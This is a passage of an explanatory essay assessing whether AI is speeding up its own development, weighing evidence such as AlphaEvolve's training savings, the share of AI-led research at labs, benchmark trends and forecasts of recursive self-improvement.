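If the loop did pass the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training overall 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain to 1.98 times, and no further improvement to that process can take it past 2. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results cheaply, as in making existing programs run faster, and less with new designs that need a large training run to test.

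AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at medicine or management, because the loop needs only the first skill. The calculation also leaves out the extra revenue that better AI earns, which buys more computers for research and training. This resembles the second feedback loop in Kurzweil's law, and it could sustain an acceleration even if software alone could not, though it would probably work more slowly.

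### More work or faster progress?

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is one of the clearest examples of AI improving AI. Its language models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests score them. AlphaEvolve made one piece of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which, as Whitfill and Wu also report, cut total training time by 1 per cent. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, and simplified a circuit for a coming generation of Google's AI chips.

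Gemini models proposed the changes, so this is a real loop, and the savings are easy to check but small. The code that AlphaEvolve sped up must have accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. If software efficiency triples each year, a 1 per cent saving equals a little over three days of normal progress.

As another measure of how much work AI does, Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each of its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But if coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. The extra code may also be less valuable, since people attempt more minor tasks when code is easier to produce.

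In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Yet in its system card, the safety and capability report that accompanies a model, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

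These findings are compatible. If Claude took over projects that people would otherwise have led and finished them no faster, its share could rise from zero to 26 per cent without any change in pace. If all of its projects were additional, and of the same average value as the others, total output would rise by about 35 per cent, well short of doubling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop of improvement.

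OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat. If he is right, newer models are doing much more of the work without becoming much better at the research that the loop depends on.

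Test results vary with the kind of task. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but do poorly on complex debugging. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices with Claude's at points where a research project could go in different directions. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. This is some evidence of improving judgement, although choosing between options is easier than running a project.

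In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues independently tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the results suggest that the agents lacked research judgement more than coding skill.

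The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best outside evidence on the pace of AI progress. In Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is faster than before 2024, but the rise has not clearly accelerated since, even though AI's share of the development work grew enormously in 2026.

As with Moore's law, a steady pace could mean that AI is helping very little, or that it is helping a lot while the remaining problems get harder at about the same rate. The index also lags behind the research, because work that Claude led in August can affect the score only after the resulting model is released. An acceleration that began in the summer of 2026 might not show up until 2027.

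*From Grind to Grasp* suggests a more direct test. By its definition, a system shows recursive gain if the successor it helps to build needs less work for a similar next step, or gets further with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue over a series of systems. A company could give each new model the same research problem, computing budget and starting software, and record how much the model improved the software. Larger improvements from each successive model would be good evidence that the models were getting better at improving AI, though the company would also have to show that each model had helped to make the next.

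Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. In a METR study from August 2025, participants estimated the chance that effective computing (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave a median of 20 per cent, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast could come true without any acceleration if each successor took just as long to build the next one.
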